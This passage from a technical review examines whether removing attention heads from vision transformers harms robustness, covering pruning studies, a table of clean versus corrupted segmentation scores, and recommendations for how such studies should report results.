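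Bahador used attention maps to identify a first-layer head that attended to text and another that attended to colour bars. Other early heads attended to the edges or corners of the plot, while some heads in the middle and later layers attended only to the chirp. Switching off one head at a time raised the squared error by an average of 0.11% in the first three layers and 0.34% in layer 6.

Both effects are very small, so most of these heads seem removable one at a time. The study doesn't show that removing the text or colour-bar heads makes the model more robust. Showing this would require the ablated model to do better than the original on spectrograms with new labels or layouts. On average, removing an early head made the predictions slightly worse.

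### Head pruning on unfamiliar data

Two studies come closer to a direct test because they removed heads and then tested the models on unfamiliar data. Gabetni and colleagues removed between two and eight of the 12 heads in each layer of a ViT-Base. Without retraining, the model became less accurate and worse at out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. Fine-tuning largely restored both. A model can detect such images well and still misclassify a blurred photo of a cat, so the experiment doesn't measure any of the three main kinds of robustness.

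The Hydra Ensembles method makes several copies of one model, prunes different heads from each and merges the copies. Engineers can use noisy or otherwise uncertain images, if they have them, to decide which heads to keep. On one set of tests for detecting unfamiliar images, the ensemble beat an earlier method, ViLU, by 1.3 points. This doesn't show that pruning improves a single model, because the ensemble also combines several sets of predictions.

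*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) reports accuracy under distribution shift. It ranks the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer by a score derived from theory and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Removing up to four heads reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar data, while removing up to three improved accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images used as the unfamiliar data. A smaller network showed the same pattern. Head pruning therefore helped under distribution shift in this case, but results from a two-layer model are weak evidence about ViT-Base.

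### Clean and corrupted scores side by side

Larger studies measure corruption robustness more thoroughly but don't isolate heads. In *When Token Compression Breaks*, Nguyen and Cheung (2026) studied models that label every pixel of a scene. Their encoders were DeiT-B and versions of it pruned by NViT, which removes heads, parts of the MLPs and parts of the token vectors together. They fine-tuned every model and tested it on clean images and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

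The scores measure how much the predicted and true regions of each class overlap, and 100 is a perfect match. Changes from the unpruned model are in brackets, and the last column is the corrupted score divided by the clean score.

| Scenes | Reduction in computation | Clean score | Corrupted score | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K (varied scenes) | None | 47.22 | 35.58 | 75.3% |
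| ADE20K | 1.4 times | 47.93 (+0.71) | 36.25 (+0.67) | 75.6% |
| ADE20K | 2.6 times | 45.40 (−1.82) | 34.20 (−1.38) | 75.3% |
| ADE20K | 3.8 times | 45.30 (−1.92) | 32.86 (−2.72) | 72.5% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | None | 78.25 | 63.26 | 80.8% |
| Cityscapes | 1.6 times | 78.12 (−0.13) | 61.78 (−1.48) | 79.1% |
| Cityscapes | 2.5 times | 77.52 (−0.73) | 61.04 (−2.22) | 78.7% |
| Cityscapes | 3.7 times | 76.76 (−1.49) | 58.75 (−4.51) | 76.5% |

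On street scenes, pruning lowered scores by at least three times as many points on corrupted images as on clean ones. Mild pruning lowered them by only 0.13 points on clean images but by 1.48 points on corrupted ones. On ADE20K, the losses on clean and corrupted images were similar until the heaviest pruning.

These results fit the idea that spare capacity matters on damaged images, at least for street scenes, but the missing capacity may not have been in the heads. Nguyen and Cheung also report only one score per model, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

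A model can score higher than another on clean images and still be less robust. With about 3.5 times less computation, CTS, which keeps every head and merges similar patches, scored 73.81 on clean street scenes and 60.99 on corrupted ones. The most heavily pruned model scored higher on clean scenes (76.76) but lower on corrupted ones (58.75).

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, found little sign of such harm when they removed layers rather than heads. Removing a fifth of the blocks from a 40-layer DINOv2 model lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. They also trained new classifiers on top of pruned models for 12 other datasets. One of these tests models on satellite pictures of regions not in the training set, and another on plankton photographed with a different device from the one used for the training images.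 On both, pruned versions of DINOv2 and SwinV2 mostly did better than the complete models. The removed layers had changed their input very little, which may explain why the loss on ImageNet was small, but not why accuracy rose on these two datasets.

Two pruning studies on older image networks also give mixed results, though neither tested attention heads. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) finds that pruned ImageNet models lose substantially more accuracy than unpruned ones on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Their accuracy on ImageNet-A also falls as pruning increases. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) finds that removing weights or filters from convolutional networks leaves corruption robustness unchanged or improves it. Those networks may have had more capacity to spare, because they were classifying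 the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which is an easier task.

### Pruned models under attack

The evidence on adversarial robustness depends on the kind of attack. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that attacks became less effective after heavy pruning, but that compressed models were more vulnerable to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't inspect the model, especially if they stored their weights with less precision. The comparison covers several compression methods and doesn't isolate the effect of removing heads.

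The closest head-specific evidence is the earlier analysis of FARE by Nie and colleagues, in which most first-layer heads helped the model under attack and a few slightly harmed it. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses redundancy in vision transformers to strengthen attacks.

### Why clean validation images are not enough

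A validation score is an average, so it can hide a large loss on a rare kind of image. Suppose 250 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show fog, and removing a head makes the model misclassify 100 of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, a drop small enough to be acceptable in most pruning studies. On a dataset of only foggy images, accuracy would fall by 40 points.

Pruning methods also tend to remove this kind of head. If they rank heads by their effect on clean images, a head that matters only in fog scores about the same as one that does nothing. Nguyen and Cheung note that earlier work on classifiers found this pattern, with compressed networks keeping similar accuracy on clean images but losing disproportionately more accuracy on atypical, noisy and rare examples.

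Testing on one kind of damaged image doesn't solve the problem either, because a head could be unnecessary for blurred photographs but essential for sketches. "Removable" therefore describes a head only for the images and task tested, and only with the rest of the model as it was during the test.

### What a pruning study should report

A useful study would report clean and robust accuracy before and after pruning, with separate results for each corruption, each kind of unfamiliar image and each attack. It would report accuracy for the worst group as well as the average, and count how many images the model newly gets right and how many it newly gets wrong. If pruning corrects 500 predictions and spoils 500 others, accuracy stays the same even though the model has changed considerably. The study would also compute new adversarial alterations against the pruned model, since those that fooled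 the original may no longer work.

The study also needs the controls from the matched experiment described earlier, including separate images for choosing and testing heads, random sets of heads for comparison, and results with and without equal retraining. The random sets should come from the same layers as the chosen heads, and reporting their average and spread would be more informative than reporting the best of five. It should also state whether it removed the heads completely or only discarded their direct contributions.

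If experimenters retrain the models, the choice of training images also matters. In one experiment, *Lost in Pruning* (2021) adds some kinds of corruption to the training and retraining images and keeps other kinds for the test. This separates general robustness from the effect of training on the same kinds of corruption.

Finally, the experimenters should repeat the comparison with several independently trained models, because the random seed alone can change robustness by several points, as it did in Ponnock's experiment. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* averages its robustness results over five models for each level of pruning.
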